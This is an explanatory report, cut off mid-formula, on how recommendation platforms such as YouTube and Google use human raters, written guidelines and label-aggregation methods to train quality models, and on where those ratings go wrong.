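# Human raters and learned quality models in recommendation ranking: how written guidelines become a training signal, and where the signal is wrong

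## What a recommendation system optimises, and why judgements of quality were added

A recommendation system is the software that chooses which videos or posts a platform shows to each user, and in what order. YouTube's home page, Instagram's Explore tab and Facebook's Feed each depend on one. These systems rely mainly on predictions of how likely a person is to click, keep watching or press "like". Some platforms also pay people to judge a sample of content against written guidelines, train a model to predict those judgements for everything else, and use the model's scores to raise or lower items in the ranking. Google calls these people "raters". YouTube, which Google owns, prefers "evaluators", but the job is much the same, so this report uses "rater" for both.

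YouTube, Google Search and Meta are the best documented cases. Search differs from recommendation because the user has typed a query, but according to YouTube's *External evaluators and recommendations*, YouTube trains its raters with the same public guidelines that Google uses for search results. Findings about search can therefore help with steps that YouTube has not described, as long as they are identified as findings about search.

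### How a feed is built

No large platform can run its best model on everything it hosts. In an engineering post about Instagram Explore, Meta (2023) wrote that the available pool contains billions of items and that ranking them all would require infinite computing power and unlimited time. Platforms therefore narrow the pool in stages, each applying a more sophisticated model to fewer items. *Denoising Neural Reranker for Recommender Systems* (2025) describes this design as typical of services with large pools of content.

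Retrieval comes first, and one of the main methods on Explore uses a pair of neural networks, one for the user and one for the item. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers, and engineers train the pair so that a user's list is close to the lists of items that the user would engage with. The item network uses no information about the user, so Meta can compute the item lists in advance and store them. Retrieval is then a search for item lists close to the user's. This design makes the model less accurate because it cannot use the history between a particular user and a particular item, which Meta's engineers consider usually the most powerful evidence.

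A light ranking model then narrows the candidates. It is trained on the output of the heavier model that follows, to predict which items that model would rank near the top. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, updated in June 2026, gives the current sizes as up to 1,500 items after retrieval and 100 after the light model. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, has a six-stage funnel. *UniRec* (2026), which draws on Kuaishou's logs from early 2024, lists the stage sizes as 8,000, 3,000, 500, 100, 10 and 6 videos.

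The heavy model estimates a separate probability for each thing a user might do. A value formula, the weighted sum of those predictions, then sets the order. Meta writes its own version roughly like this:

$$\text{value} = w_{\text{click}}\,P(\text{click}) + w_{\text{like}}\,P(\text{like}) - w_{\text{see less}}\,P(\text{see less}) + \dots$$

Here *P* is a predicted probability and *w* is a weight chosen by people at the company. With invented weights of 1, 5 and 10, and the third term subtracted, a post with probabilities of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.01 scores 0.30, and a post with probabilities of 0.20, 0.06 and 0.01 scores 0.40. The second post ranks higher although users are less likely to click on it. X also computes a weighted combination of predicted engagement for its For You feed, and Meta orders Facebook's Feed by a "relevance score" that combines many predictions. On Explore, a final step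 can remove or lower items based on what Meta calls integrity-related scores, or separate consecutive posts by the same author.

Meta has published a long list of the predictions it makes for Explore, and almost all of them are about what users will do. They include the chance that a user will follow the author, save the post, watch more than 95% of a video, give up on a reel within three seconds, or reuse its audio. None concerns whether a post is accurate. *A Long-term Value Prediction Framework In Video Ranking* (2026) calls predicting immediate responses the dominant approach in industrial recommenders.

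### From clicks to judgements of quality

Each of those predictions is a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that a platform uses in place of something it wants. Suppose 100 people click on video A and 20 of them stay past the first minute, while 60 click on video B and 50 stay. A ranks first by clicks but second by the number who stayed. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a ranking system at Google for a large video platform. It argues that no single behaviour, whether clicking, rating or commenting, reflects a video's true value to the user. The system combined estimates of several behaviours.

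YouTube tried its proxies more or less one after another, as Cristos Goodrow, its head of engineering, recounted in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). In 2008 the site ranked videos by overall popularity. It then moved to personalised predictions, with clicks as the main sign of interest, and by 2011 Goodrow's team could see the problem with clicks. A viewer looking for footage of a Wimbledon match might click on a promising thumbnail and find a fan in a bedroom talking about the match, then click on another video and find another fan. The system counted every click as a success, even though the viewer hadn't found the footage.

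In March 2012 YouTube made watch time its main measure. Its notice to uploaders, *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012), compared ranking by clicks to recommending a television show because many people had briefly flipped past it. Views immediately fell by 20%. In Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, Goodrow recalled that this caused alarm, which eased because as many people as before were visiting the site and they were watching for longer. In the fuller text on VideoNuze, he recalled an uploader complaining about having to go back to work after living off videos that Goodrow considered misleading.

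The fall in views shows how far views and watch time disagreed as proxies for what viewers valued. It doesn't show that watch time was the better proxy. Nor would a rise in watch time, since engineers had just retuned the system to increase it. YouTube's *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012) assumed that more viewing was a signal that people were happier with what they had found, and noted that it also meant more revenue.

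Goodrow had given up the assumption by 2021. He described staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language, and wrote that YouTube did not want viewers to regret the time they spent watching. By then, the company had started asking viewers to rate videos in surveys and counting only time spent on highly rated videos as "valued watchtime". It also predicted how viewers who had not replied would have answered. A spokeswoman said in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) that the company began shifting towards satisfaction in 2016.

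Satisfaction surveys measure how viewers felt about a video, not whether its claims are true. Goodrow gives the example of a video claiming that the Earth is flat. A viewer may report being very satisfied with it, but YouTube still does not want to recommend it. Viewers who have just been persuaded by a false claim are poorly placed to judge its accuracy, and the more persuasive the claim, the better the video's ratings may be. Better surveys of the same viewers do not solve this problem. Goodrow confined the point to news and information, and wrote that clicks, watch time and surveys work well for music and entertainment.

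Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, had raised a related objection with Bergen and Shaw two years earlier, that the people who give feedback on a channel are mostly those who chose to watch it. A score built on viewers' feedback assumes that an extremist's audience will dislike extremism, which she thought was very far from the truth. On the five latest videos of Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy, she counted more than 30 likes for every dislike. Feedback can also err in the other direction. Bergen and Shaw describe organised campaigns in which viewers leave large numbers of dislikes and negative survey answers.

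A personalised recommendation system can promote a video that most viewers would dislike, because it looks for the people who will like it. Some of Goodrow's own evidence seems to weaken his case, but this problem remains even if his figures are right. He wrote that flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average than videos that say the Earth is round, and that YouTube's surveys find such material satisfies only a very small portion of viewers. The company did not publish the method behind these figures. Suppose that 2 viewers in 100 would give a flat-earth video five stars and the other 98 would give it one. The average rating would be only 1.08, but the better the system's predictions, the more reliably it will recommend the video to those two viewers.

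YouTube responded in January 2019 by announcing that raters and outside experts would help train its recommender. It would recommend less borderline content, its term for content that comes close to breaking the platform's rules, and less content that could misinform people in harmful ways. The videos stayed on the site, and subscribers and people searching could still come across them. Human review was also partly a technical necessity. Reza Zadeh of Matroid, a video-analysis company, told Bergen and Shaw that software in 2019 could find every video about the moon landing but struggled to tell which ones denied it.

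According to Goodrow, YouTube was already using classifiers in 2011 to keep racy or violent videos out of recommendations, a year before it started using watch time, and it demoted sensational tabloid material in 2015. In 2019 the type of judgement changed. Raters now had to assess whether information was sound, which is harder to tell from watching a video than whether it is racy.

### Who judges, and what the judgements are for

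YouTube draws on three groups of people with different knowledge. Viewers who answer surveys can report little beyond their own experience. Raters use the guidelines to assess matters such as a speaker's reputation or a video's potential for harm, but most have no special knowledge of the subject. Outside experts supply that knowledge in some fields; Goodrow gives the example of medical doctors for health content.

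Raters are also separate from YouTube's moderators, who decide whether a video breaks the rules and must be removed. A moderator's decision applies to that video, while a rater's score matters mainly through what a model learns from it. Goodrow said YouTube did not simply remove borderline content because misinformation changes quickly, often lacks a clear consensus, and can look different to people from different backgrounds. That is a fair argument against removal, but the same difficulties affect rating, since raters have to score this contested material.

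A platform can use ratings to test a change to its ranking, or to train a model that does the ranking. Sullivan (2020), in *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better*, described how Google tests changes to search. Google takes a sample of perhaps a few hundred queries and shows raters two sets of results for each, one from the current system and one from a proposed revision. The raters score every page, and the totals help Google decide whether the revision is an improvement. In 2019 the company ran 383,605 quality tests and 62,937 side-by-side experiments of this kind, and made more than 3,600 changes to search. Sullivan stressed that a page's rating does not directly affect where that page ranks, and Google repeats this on a more recent page, which reports 719,326 tests.

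Ratings can also be used for training, as examples from which a model learns. YouTube has said since 2019 that its raters' feedback helps to "evaluate, train, and improve" its systems. For Google's search engine, the evidence came out more slowly. Marie Haynes, who writes about Google's raters, quotes a sentence that Google added to the guidelines in July 2022, according to which ratings also supply examples of helpful and unhelpful results. The September 2025 remedies opinion in the American antitrust case against Google, in a passage that Hobo Web reproduces, names raters' scores as one of two main sources of data for RankEmbed, a search ranking model. The other is logs from 70 days of searches. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia also placed signals from models such as RankEmbed among the top-level inputs to a web page's final score.

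Given this, Sullivan's assurance holds only if "directly" is read strictly. A page does not rise because one rater liked it, but the combined ratings shape a model that helps score every page.

Rater errors affect a platform differently in testing and in training. If one rater misjudges one page during a test, the average score hardly changes, and engineers review the result before changing anything. If raters share a mistaken view of some type of video and their scores are used for training, the model can learn the mistake and repeat it on every video of that type, including the great majority that raters never see.

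### Measuring a model's mistakes

Engineers call a model a reward model if it predicts a human judgement and they build the ranking to increase its output. Examples include quality models, trained on raters' judgements, and survey models, trained on viewers' answers. If a quality model predicts scores of 4.2 and 2.6 out of 5 for two videos that nobody has rated, the ranking favours the first. If raters would have given both a 3, that advantage is entirely due to the model's error. Some researchers use the word "reward" more broadly. In *ReAlign* (2026), the reward that guides the ranking combines predicted clicks, watch time, likes and shares, with no rater involved.

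Three figures measure how well a model identifies a category such as borderline content. For example, a set of 10,000 videos might contain 100 that are truly borderline.

- **Prevalence** is the share of all items that belong to the category: 100 of 10,000, or 1%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that the model flagged rightly. If it flags 150 videos and 75 of them are borderline, precision is 50%.
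- **Recall** is the share of items in the category that the model found: 75 of 100, or 75%.

The model in this example wrongly flags only 75 of 9,900 harmless videos, well under 1%, yet half of the videos it demotes are harmless because so few videos are harmful to begin with. The scale is realistic, since YouTube expected its 2019 change to apply to less than 1% of the content on the site. But that is the share YouTube meant to act on, which may differ from the prevalence. In the example, the model acts on 150 videos, while the category contains 100.

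The example also assumes that somebody knows which 100 videos are truly borderline, but no platform has such a list. Instead, YouTube gives raters guidelines to apply, combines several raters' scores for the same video into a label, trains a model on the labels, and uses the model's predictions in ranking. A YouTube leaflet outlines the same process, in which external evaluators assess each video more than once, and machine-learning systems build models from their consensus and then review videos at scale. An error can enter at any step, and a rater who faithfully follows a bad guideline will pass its fault on to the label, the model and the feed.

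## The written guidelines and the rater's task

YouTube's raters learn their job from a manual that Google wrote for judging web pages. Its title is *General Guidelines*, but most people know it as the Search Quality Rater Guidelines. The current edition came out on 11 September 2025 and has 182 pages. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) still described that edition as current on 2 October 2026.

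Google changed little in that edition. It revised its definitions of sensitive topics and added examples for rating AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear with search results. Google called the update minor, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*. The January 2025 edition changed more, growing from 170 pages to 181. It added the manual's first definition of generative AI and new sections on spam. Raters may now give the lowest grade to a page if its main content came from automated tools and adds little value.

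The November 2023 revision mattered more for video. Google simplified the definitions for one of the manual's two scales (Tucker, 2023) and added examples from popular platforms and video formats.

A YouTube video fits the manual's definition of a web page. The video is the page's main content, and the person or organisation that runs the channel is its creator. It is less clear how much of the rest of the manual applies to YouTube, and a spokesperson declined to explain on the record when Gizmodo asked in 2019.

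### The two scales

Page Quality measures how well a page achieves its purpose. In Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), no helpful purpose ranks above another, so a humour page can score as high as an encyclopaedia entry. Google's examples of the highest grade include a music video by the band OK Go and a film student's video about his mother's cat. Raters work in a fixed order:

1. Give the lowest grade if the page has a harmful purpose or deceives people about its purpose.
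2. Give the lowest grade if the page could cause harm as the manual defines it, or if it is untrustworthy or spam.
3. Otherwise, grade the page by how well it achieves its purpose.

The grades are Lowest, Low, Medium, High and Highest, with a half-step between each adjacent pair, which makes nine positions. The order of the steps matters because steps 1 and 2 override everything else. A well-made video from a famous hospital gets Lowest if it contains harmfully misleading information. Google specifically tells raters to check government and university pages for harm too.

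At step 3, raters consider how much effort, originality, and talent or skill went into the main content and, for informational pages, how accurate it is. The standard varies with the format, so a short clip on social media needs less effort than a documentary. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Helpful Content Page With Main Content & EOT/SA* reports that Google has since added the same criteria to its public advice for website owners. One example there of little or no effort is a large amount of AI-generated text that nobody has checked or curated.

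Needs Met, the other scale, measures how well a result serves someone who typed a particular query. Its grades run from Fails to Meet through Slightly, Moderately and Highly Meets to Fully Meets. An encyclopaedia article about cash machines is very helpful to someone searching for the history of cash machines and useless to someone looking for one nearby, although its quality is the same in both cases.

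Needs Met rates how well a result answers a query, and a recommendation feed has no query. YouTube also asks its raters about search results and the relevance of certain videos, and something like Needs Met would suit those questions. YouTube's published questions about which videos to promote or demote are much closer to Page Quality.

### Trust, expertise and topics that can cause harm

Google uses four criteria, abbreviated E-E-A-T, to help raters decide whether a page deserves to be believed:

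- **Experience** is first-hand knowledge of the subject, such as a reviewer's use of the product under review.
- **Expertise** is the necessary knowledge or skill. An electrician has it for advice on rewiring a house, and an enthusiast for antique homes does not.
- **Authoritativeness** means being the source that people go to on a subject, as the official government page is for renewing a passport.
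- **Trust** is the extent to which the page is accurate, honest, safe and reliable.

Trust matters more than experience, expertise and authoritativeness. Google's example is a financial scammer, whose page scores low even if the scammer is highly experienced and the leading authority on running scams.

How much trust a page needs depends on its subject. Google applies its strictest standards to "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL) topics, where bad information could damage people's health, finances or safety, or the welfare of society. YMYL also covers elections, voting and trust in public institutions. Google treats YMYL as a spectrum. When to go to the emergency room is clearly YMYL, how often to replace a toothbrush may be, and how often to wash jeans is not. Google asks unsure raters to consider whether a careful person would consult experts to prevent harm or be content to ask friends.

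Non-experts can also be acceptable sources on these topics. A forum discussion in which patients describe coping with liver cancer treatment can score high if it is safe and consistent with expert consensus. But Google considers a comparison of treatments and life expectancies best left to experts. A video can easily contain both kinds of content, with a personal story followed by advice drawn from it.

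Raters must give Lowest to several types of harmful misinformation, including claims that contradict widely accepted facts, such as a false election date; claims that contradict well-established expert consensus, such as that lemons cure cancer; and theories without any reasonable evidence, such as that world leaders are lizard people. Google exempts matters open to reasonable debate and warns raters that controversial or one-sided content is not automatically harmful.

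In every Page Quality task, the rater must research the reputation of the site or creator by searching for what other people have written about them, leaving out the site's own pages. If the site's description of itself conflicts with what reputable independent sources report, the rater must trust the independent sources. News articles, Wikipedia entries, prizes and recommendations from professional societies can count as evidence. Small sites and ordinary people often have no reputation to find. Google tells raters to treat that as neutral and pay more attention to the other criteria.

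### YouTube's questions, applied to one video

YouTube has published a shorter set of questions for its raters. To judge how authoritative a video is, raters consider whether it delivers what it promises or achieves its goal, what expertise that goal requires, and what reputation the speaker and channel have. They also identify the main topic and decide whether the video is primarily satire. The higher the score, the more YouTube promotes the video for news and information.

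To identify borderline content, raters consider whether a video is inaccurate, misleading or deceptive, whether it is insensitive or intolerant, and whether it is harmful or could cause harm. YouTube presents both lists as incomplete.

Suppose a retired nurse posts an 11-minute video called "How I Got Off My Blood Pressure Tablets in 90 Days". She describes her diet and her daily walks, and mentions that her doctor approved. In the ninth minute she tells viewers that most people could do the same in three months, and jokes about people who would rather swallow a pill than take a walk. Two careful raters, Ana and Ben, watch the whole video.

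| Question | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Does it deliver on its promise? | Yes. The title promises her story, and she tells it. | No. Viewers will take the title as a promise about their own tablets. |
| What expertise does it need? | Life experience, since she describes what she did herself. | A doctor's, since she advises people about medication. |
| What is the speaker's reputation? | Good. Commenters find her helpful and know that she was a nurse. | Unknown. No medical body or news article mentions her. |
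| What is the main topic? | Diet and exercise. | Treatment of high blood pressure. |
| Is it primarily satire? | No. | No. |
| Is it inaccurate or misleading? | Mostly not. Diet and exercise can lower blood pressure. | Yes. She has no evidence that most people could stop their tablets. |
| Is it insensitive or intolerant? | No. The joke is mild. | Somewhat. She mocks people who depend on medicine. |
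| Is it harmful? | Probably not. She involved her doctor. | Yes. Some viewers may stop their tablets without asking anyone. |

Ana and Ben agree only about satire. Neither was careless, and both can find support in the manual. Google accepts other users' comments as evidence about creators who are not professionals, which supports Ana, but on YMYL topics it wants experts' opinions of a site, as Ben does. Google values people sharing their life experience, but it counts health advice as harmful if it contradicts expert consensus and could keep someone from life-saving treatment. Raters must consider the most vulnerable viewers.

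Raters have even less guidance on the word "insensitive". The closest test in Google's manual is whether content promotes, condones or incites hatred of a particular group, with an exemption for comedy that is not mean-spirited. YouTube's question therefore covers more than the manual its raters learn from.

Their disagreement about harm has by far the largest effect. On Google's scale, Ana would then assess how well the video achieves its purpose, and might choose High. If Ben considers the claim in the ninth minute harmfully misleading, he has to choose Lowest. A modest disagreement about one sentence therefore puts their ratings at nearly opposite ends of the scale. A more specific rule, such as that only doctors may advise on stopping medication, would bring their ratings closer, but it would also lower the ratings of patients' accounts that most doctors would consider harmless.

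### Recruitment, pay and time

Outside companies employ all of Google's search raters. Rijo reports that Google put their number at about 16,000 in November 2023, including 7,000 in North America. Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice president of search, told a federal court that year that raters are expected to read the guidelines and take a test before they start.

Cyrus Shepard, who advises businesses on how to rank higher in Google, applied to be a Google search quality rater to see whether he could get the job. In *I Secretly Worked As A Google Search Quality Rater (You Can Too)*, he recalls that he took the tests without studying and failed. He passed after studying on and off for about two weeks, helped by practice tests that came with the application, and writes that many applicants never pass. The work was part-time and paid around $15 an hour in the United States, with virtually no benefits.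 A confidentiality agreement limited what he could reveal.

Google later ended its contract with Appen, Shepard's employer, and he lost the job. He wrote that, to his knowledge, no raters were left in North America, and he repeated speculation that unionisation and higher wages were the reason. He gave no evidence for either claim. His pay figure comes from one contractor before the Appen contract ended, so it is a poor guide to what raters earn in 2026.

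All of this concerns search. YouTube told Gizmodo in 2019 that its raters were also external, and described them as "everyday people across the US". By 2021 it used raters from around the world.

The entry tests check whether people can apply Google's manual as Google intends, not whether they know about blood pressure. Raters who feel they lack the expertise for a task can return it and select that as the reason. One of Google's examples is a query about the secretion of the hormone cortisol. But raters may have to explain their returns, depending on the number and type of tasks, which gives a contractor some reason to keep a difficult task and guess.

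Time limits make guessing more likely. Google tells raters to spend a few minutes examining the main content and to research doubtful claims "to the extent the task time allows". The section on harmful misinformation, where careful checking takes longest, uses versions of that phrase twice.

Suppose Ben has ten minutes to rate the nurse's eleven-minute video. If he skips through it, he may miss the claim in the ninth minute, and if he does hear it, he won't have time to check it against the medical research. He can search for the nurse's name in less than a minute. Under a time limit, raters will rely more on evidence they can gather quickly, such as a speaker's credentials, and less on whether the speaker is right. This most benefits polished videos in which a person with a good reputation makes a false claim.

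### Suggestions from a model

*A human-ML collaboration framework for improving video content reviews*, by Deodhar, Ma and colleagues at Google, describes how limited time affects the review of long videos. Its subjects were moderators, but raters would recognise their difficulty. The moderators had to identify hundreds of narrowly defined violations and could not watch everything. They guessed which parts to watch, missed brief violations, and reached different conclusions when they had watched different parts.

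The company had about 400 generalist moderators with productivity targets and 150 experts without fixed targets. The experts had time to review each video thoroughly, and the researchers credit this for the experts' better decisions. But the experts had also earned their positions through a record of better decisions, so the extra time may explain only part of the difference.

To help the generalists, the researchers trained a model on segments that moderators had marked as violations. The model scores every short stretch of a new video for each type of violation. In the original design, moderators saw the scores for 7 types as line graphs along the video's timeline and could jump to the peaks. A later design covered 18 types, marked suspicious segments in advance, and let moderators accept or reject each mark. The researchers set the threshold for marking a segment to find as many violations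 as possible while keeping at least 40% of the marks correct.

For the test, two generalists and one expert reviewed each video independently, and the expert's decision counted as the right answer. Precision and recall improved with the graphs, and the marked segments brought further large gains in quality. With the graphs, moderators spent 14% less time on violating videos longer than ten minutes and 20% less on those longer than half an hour. Moderators took 3% more time with the marked segments than with the graphs, but submitted 24% more segments per video.

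Moderators who see a model's suggestions might rely on them too heavily, which is known as automation bias. They might accept suggestions without checking them, or stop looking for violations the model missed. Deodhar and colleagues saw little evidence of either. Moderators accepted 35% of the suggestions, close to the 40% the researchers had aimed for, and 56% of the segments they submitted did not overlap with any suggestion.

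Those figures show that moderators didn't simply accept every suggestion, but they are also consistent with a subtler bias. If 40 of 100 suggestions are correct, a moderator who accepts 35 might have accepted 35 correct ones, or 20 correct and 15 wrong. The 56% shows that moderators kept looking elsewhere, but they may have looked less carefully than they would have without help. The comparison with experts is better evidence because it measures wrong decisions directly, and its results favour the suggestions. However, it tests only the final decision on each video, while the model learns from the individual segments.

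A bias in those segments could reinforce itself, since each new version of the model trains on labels that an earlier version influenced. The researchers guarded against one consequence by measuring the model's progress on labels that moderators had made without marked suggestions. Rejected suggestions also improved the training data. Before moderators could reject suggestions, the model's examples of harmless video came from videos in which nobody had marked a violation, and nobody had watched some of that footage.

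A model's suggestions would probably bias quality raters more than moderators. A moderator can look at a marked scene and see whether it contains nudity. If a model marked the ninth minute of the nurse's video as misinformation, Ben could replay it and still not know whether she was right, so he would have little basis for rejecting the suggestion.

### Who decides what is borderline

When YouTube announced its 2019 change, Gizmodo asked who would define borderline content. A spokesperson replied, "We don't determine what is borderline under our policies," and said the company relied on raters and experts. YouTube asked these reviewers whether a video promoted unsubstantiated conspiracy theories or verifiably inaccurate information. Gizmodo objected that outsiders of unknown expertise and affiliation were in effect writing the rules for one of the world's most visited websites.

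Google forbids raters to base ratings on their own opinions, religious beliefs or political views. YouTube is not supposed to decide either, so much of the judgement in Google's manual comes from reputations and published rankings. One of the manual's examples of a page that deserves the Highest rating is health information on a hospital's website. The rater learns from Wikipedia that *U.S. News & World Report* ranks the hospital among the top four in the United States, and Google concludes from this ranking, rather than from a check of the page's claims, that users can trust the site's medical information.

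Relying on outside reputation is often sensible, because most raters are not doctors and a leading hospital is more likely than a stranger to be right about meningitis. It also makes it harder for YouTube to favour its own opinions. It works less well for newcomers and for people who are right before the experts are. Google treats a missing reputation as neutral, which gives newcomers some protection, but dissenters have less because a harmful claim that contradicts expert consensus gets the Lowest rating whoever makes it.

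Expert consensus can also change. YouTube has said that it updated its removal rules after health authorities revised their COVID-19 guidance, including the rules on videos questioning the effectiveness of masks. A rating made before such a change would reflect the earlier advice, and a model trained on it could keep applying that advice.

YouTube's claim that it does not determine what is borderline is hard to accept fully. The company chose the manual, gave the raters their questions and decided what would happen to videos with bad scores. The raters applied those choices to individual videos.

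YouTube takes responsibility for its removal rules much more openly than for its handling of borderline content. To develop a removal rule, staff watch dozens or even hundreds of videos to see what each possible version would remove. Executives review the preferred version, and the company's leaders, including its chief executive, give final approval. Experienced moderators then test the instructions, followed by hundreds of other moderators, and staff revise the wording until the larger group is highly accurate too, which can take months. For borderline content, Gizmodo repeatedly asked who the raters and experts were and which organisations they belonged to, but YouTube named no one.

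## Combining raters who disagree into one label

Ana and Ben gave the nurse's video almost opposite ratings, but a model usually learns from one quality label per video. YouTube wrote in *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* (December 2019) that each video it sends to raters receives up to nine opinions, and that some critical areas require certified experts, such as doctors for videos about specific treatments. By then, models built on the raters' consensus were helping to review hundreds of thousands of hours of video every day. In 2021, YouTube added that it combines the answers about borderline content into a score for how likely a video is to be borderline or contain harmful misinformation.

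YouTube did not explain in either place how it combines the answers, what counts as consensus when nine raters split five to four, or whether a doctor's opinion counts more than another rater's. Each of these choices can change a video's label even if every rater's answer stays the same.

### Votes and averages

The simplest method is a majority vote, which *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes as the usual one in practice. It works well if nearly all raters would give the same answer. Suppose instead that 60% of all the raters YouTube could ask would call a certain video borderline. The chance that at least five of nine randomly chosen raters say so is

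$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{\,9-k}\approx 0.73$$

In the other 27% of cases the video gets the opposite label, although nobody was careless. If YouTube sent the video to two separate panels, they would reach different verdicts 39% of the time. Panels become much more consistent as opinion becomes less divided:

| Share of all raters who would say "borderline" | Chance that a panel of nine says so | Chance that two panels disagree |
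|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 73% | 39% |
| 75% | 95% | 9% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.2% |

Averaging works better for scores than for yes-or-no answers, but it can hide a split. On a scale from 1 for Google's Lowest grade to 5 for Highest, five raters might agree with Ana and give the nurse's video a 4, while four agree with Ben and give it a 1. The average is 2.67, a little below Medium, a grade none of the nine chose. A dull video that six raters grade Medium and three grade Low also averages 2.67. A model trained on averages would learn that the two videos are equally good, even though the nurse's video is either quite good or dangerous.

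Averages also depend on who is on the panel, because people use scales differently. In a comparison of methods for rating aesthetic quality, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that one rater's average score was 2.30 out of 5 and another's was 3.65. The share of scores at the top or bottom of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%, depending on the rater. *Public Service Algorithm* (2025), which describes a system for selecting news by editorial values, found that several editors were stricter than their colleagues on every criterion.

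Differences in strictness can make raters look less reliable than they are. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) examined ratings of conversations with chatbots that make recommendations. On most criteria, the standard measure of a single rater's reliability was zero. Much of the disagreement arose because some raters were consistently harsher than others, and raters agreed considerably more on how the conversations ranked against each other.

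A platform can correct for this by measuring each score against that rater's own average, but this assumes that raters have seen similar material. A rater who received a batch of bad videos would look strict, and the correction would raise scores that should have stayed low. Another option is to show raters two items and ask which is better. The aesthetic raters were closer to the group's consensus when they compared pairs than when they gave scores. But comparisons only rank items, so they can show that one video is more misleading than another but not whether either is misleading enough to demote.

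### Estimating each rater's errors

A majority vote counts a careful rater and a careless one equally. The Dawid-Skene method, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, estimates how accurate each rater is and what the true labels are at the same time, even if nobody knows either to begin with. For borderline content it would work like this:

1. Take the majority's answer as a first guess at each video's true label.
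2. Count how often each rater disagreed with those labels, separately for videos labelled borderline and videos labelled harmless. Each rater now has two error rates, so the method can distinguish a strict rater from a lenient one.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability that each video is borderline, giving reliable raters more weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

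Suppose that one rater is right 95% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The accurate rater calls a video borderline and the other two call it harmless. If both kinds of video are equally common among those sent for rating, the odds that the video is borderline are

$$\frac{0.95}{0.05}\times\frac{0.4}{0.6}\times\frac{0.4}{0.6}\approx 8.4$$

or a probability of about 89%. A majority vote would have labelled the video harmless.

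*STABLEVAL* (2026) used simulations to compare these methods for scoring AI systems. The error of majority voting rose sharply when some raters were adversarial, and also rose when strict and lenient raters were mixed. Dawid-Skene was much less affected in both cases. More labels per item reduced the error of every method. These results support Dawid-Skene when each item has a correct answer, as the method assumes.

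How to interpret a disagreement depends on that assumption. Suppose six of nine raters call a video borderline. If each rater is right 80% of the time and errs independently, Dawid-Skene puts the probability that the video is borderline above 98%, because it treats the three dissenters as mistaken. If the raters hold different views, we can report only that two-thirds of them considered the video borderline. YouTube's score for "how likely" a video is to be borderline could be either a probability of this kind or a share of raters.

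Dawid-Skene also measures accuracy by agreement with other raters, so it can underrate experts. If one doctor sits on panels with eight people who share a popular misconception about a drug, the doctor will look like the unreliable one. The same happens to people with a consistent minority view. *NUTMEG* (2025) warns that older models of this type can lead a platform to mistake good raters who systematically disagree for bad ones. It proposes a method that estimates separate answers for different groups of raters. In tests with known answers, the method's estimates of raters' competence correlated at 0.81 with their true competence, and were about as good for the minority as for the majority. Its estimates of how much real disagreement there was were less accurate when the true amount was very high or very low.

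Platforms can avoid some of this circularity by including videos whose correct label they already know and weighting raters by their accuracy on those videos. Doctors could supply the correct labels for medical claims, but nobody can supply them as easily for whether a joke is insensitive.

### Measuring agreement

Before trusting a label, engineers want to know how well the raters agreed. The percentage of matching answers is misleading if one answer is rare. Suppose Ana and Ben each flag 5 of 100 videos as borderline, but only one video appears on both lists. Their answers match on 92 videos, the one they both flagged and the 91 that neither flagged. Yet they agree on only one of the nine videos that either of them flagged.

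Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept flagging at the same rate but chose videos at random:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two raters who each flag 5% of videos at random would agree 90.5% of the time, so Ana and Ben's 92% agreement gives a kappa of 0.16. If each had flagged half of the videos, the same 92% would have given 0.84. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) attributes to Feinstein and Cicchetti the observation that kappa can be low even when agreement is high.

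Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction by comparing the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement expected by chance:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Unlike Cohen's kappa, alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it suits panels of up to nine people. It can also weight disagreements by size, so that a split between High and Lowest counts for more than one between High and Medium.

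*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a case in which the raw agreement percentage was misleading. People labelled about 24,000 tweets for hate speech, and the labelling company reported 92% agreement. Raters labelled 5% of the tweets hate speech by majority vote, but only 1.3% unanimously. So at least one rater disagreed on about three-quarters of the tweets that a majority called hate speech.

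Neither kappa nor alpha measures whether raters are right. Raters who all trust the same famous hospital will agree perfectly about its video even if the video makes a false claim. A platform can also raise agreement by replacing a hard question with an easy one, such as whether the speaker has a medical degree.

### Careless errors and real differences of view

Raters disagree partly because they make mistakes, such as missing a sentence, misreading a question or pressing the wrong button. Adding raters makes these mistakes less likely to change the majority label. For example, if every rater would call a video borderline when paying attention, but each independently makes a mistake 10% of the time, the majority of nine raters will be right more than 99.9% of the time.

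Extra raters help much less when the disagreement is a real difference of view. If 60% of raters would call a video borderline, the chance that a majority of the panel does so is 73% with 9 raters, about 85% with 25, and about 98% with 101. A larger panel makes the label more stable, but 40% of raters would still disagree with it.

One set of nine answers cannot separate the two causes, since a lone dissenter may have slipped or may mean it. Asking the same person again can help, and Gordon and colleagues built their method, the disagreement deconvolution, on this idea. They wanted to find each rater's "primary label", the answer that the person would give most often if asked repeatedly without remembering earlier answers. If a rater gives some other answer with probability $f$, two answers to the same yes-or-no question will differ with probability

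$$r=2f(1-f)$$

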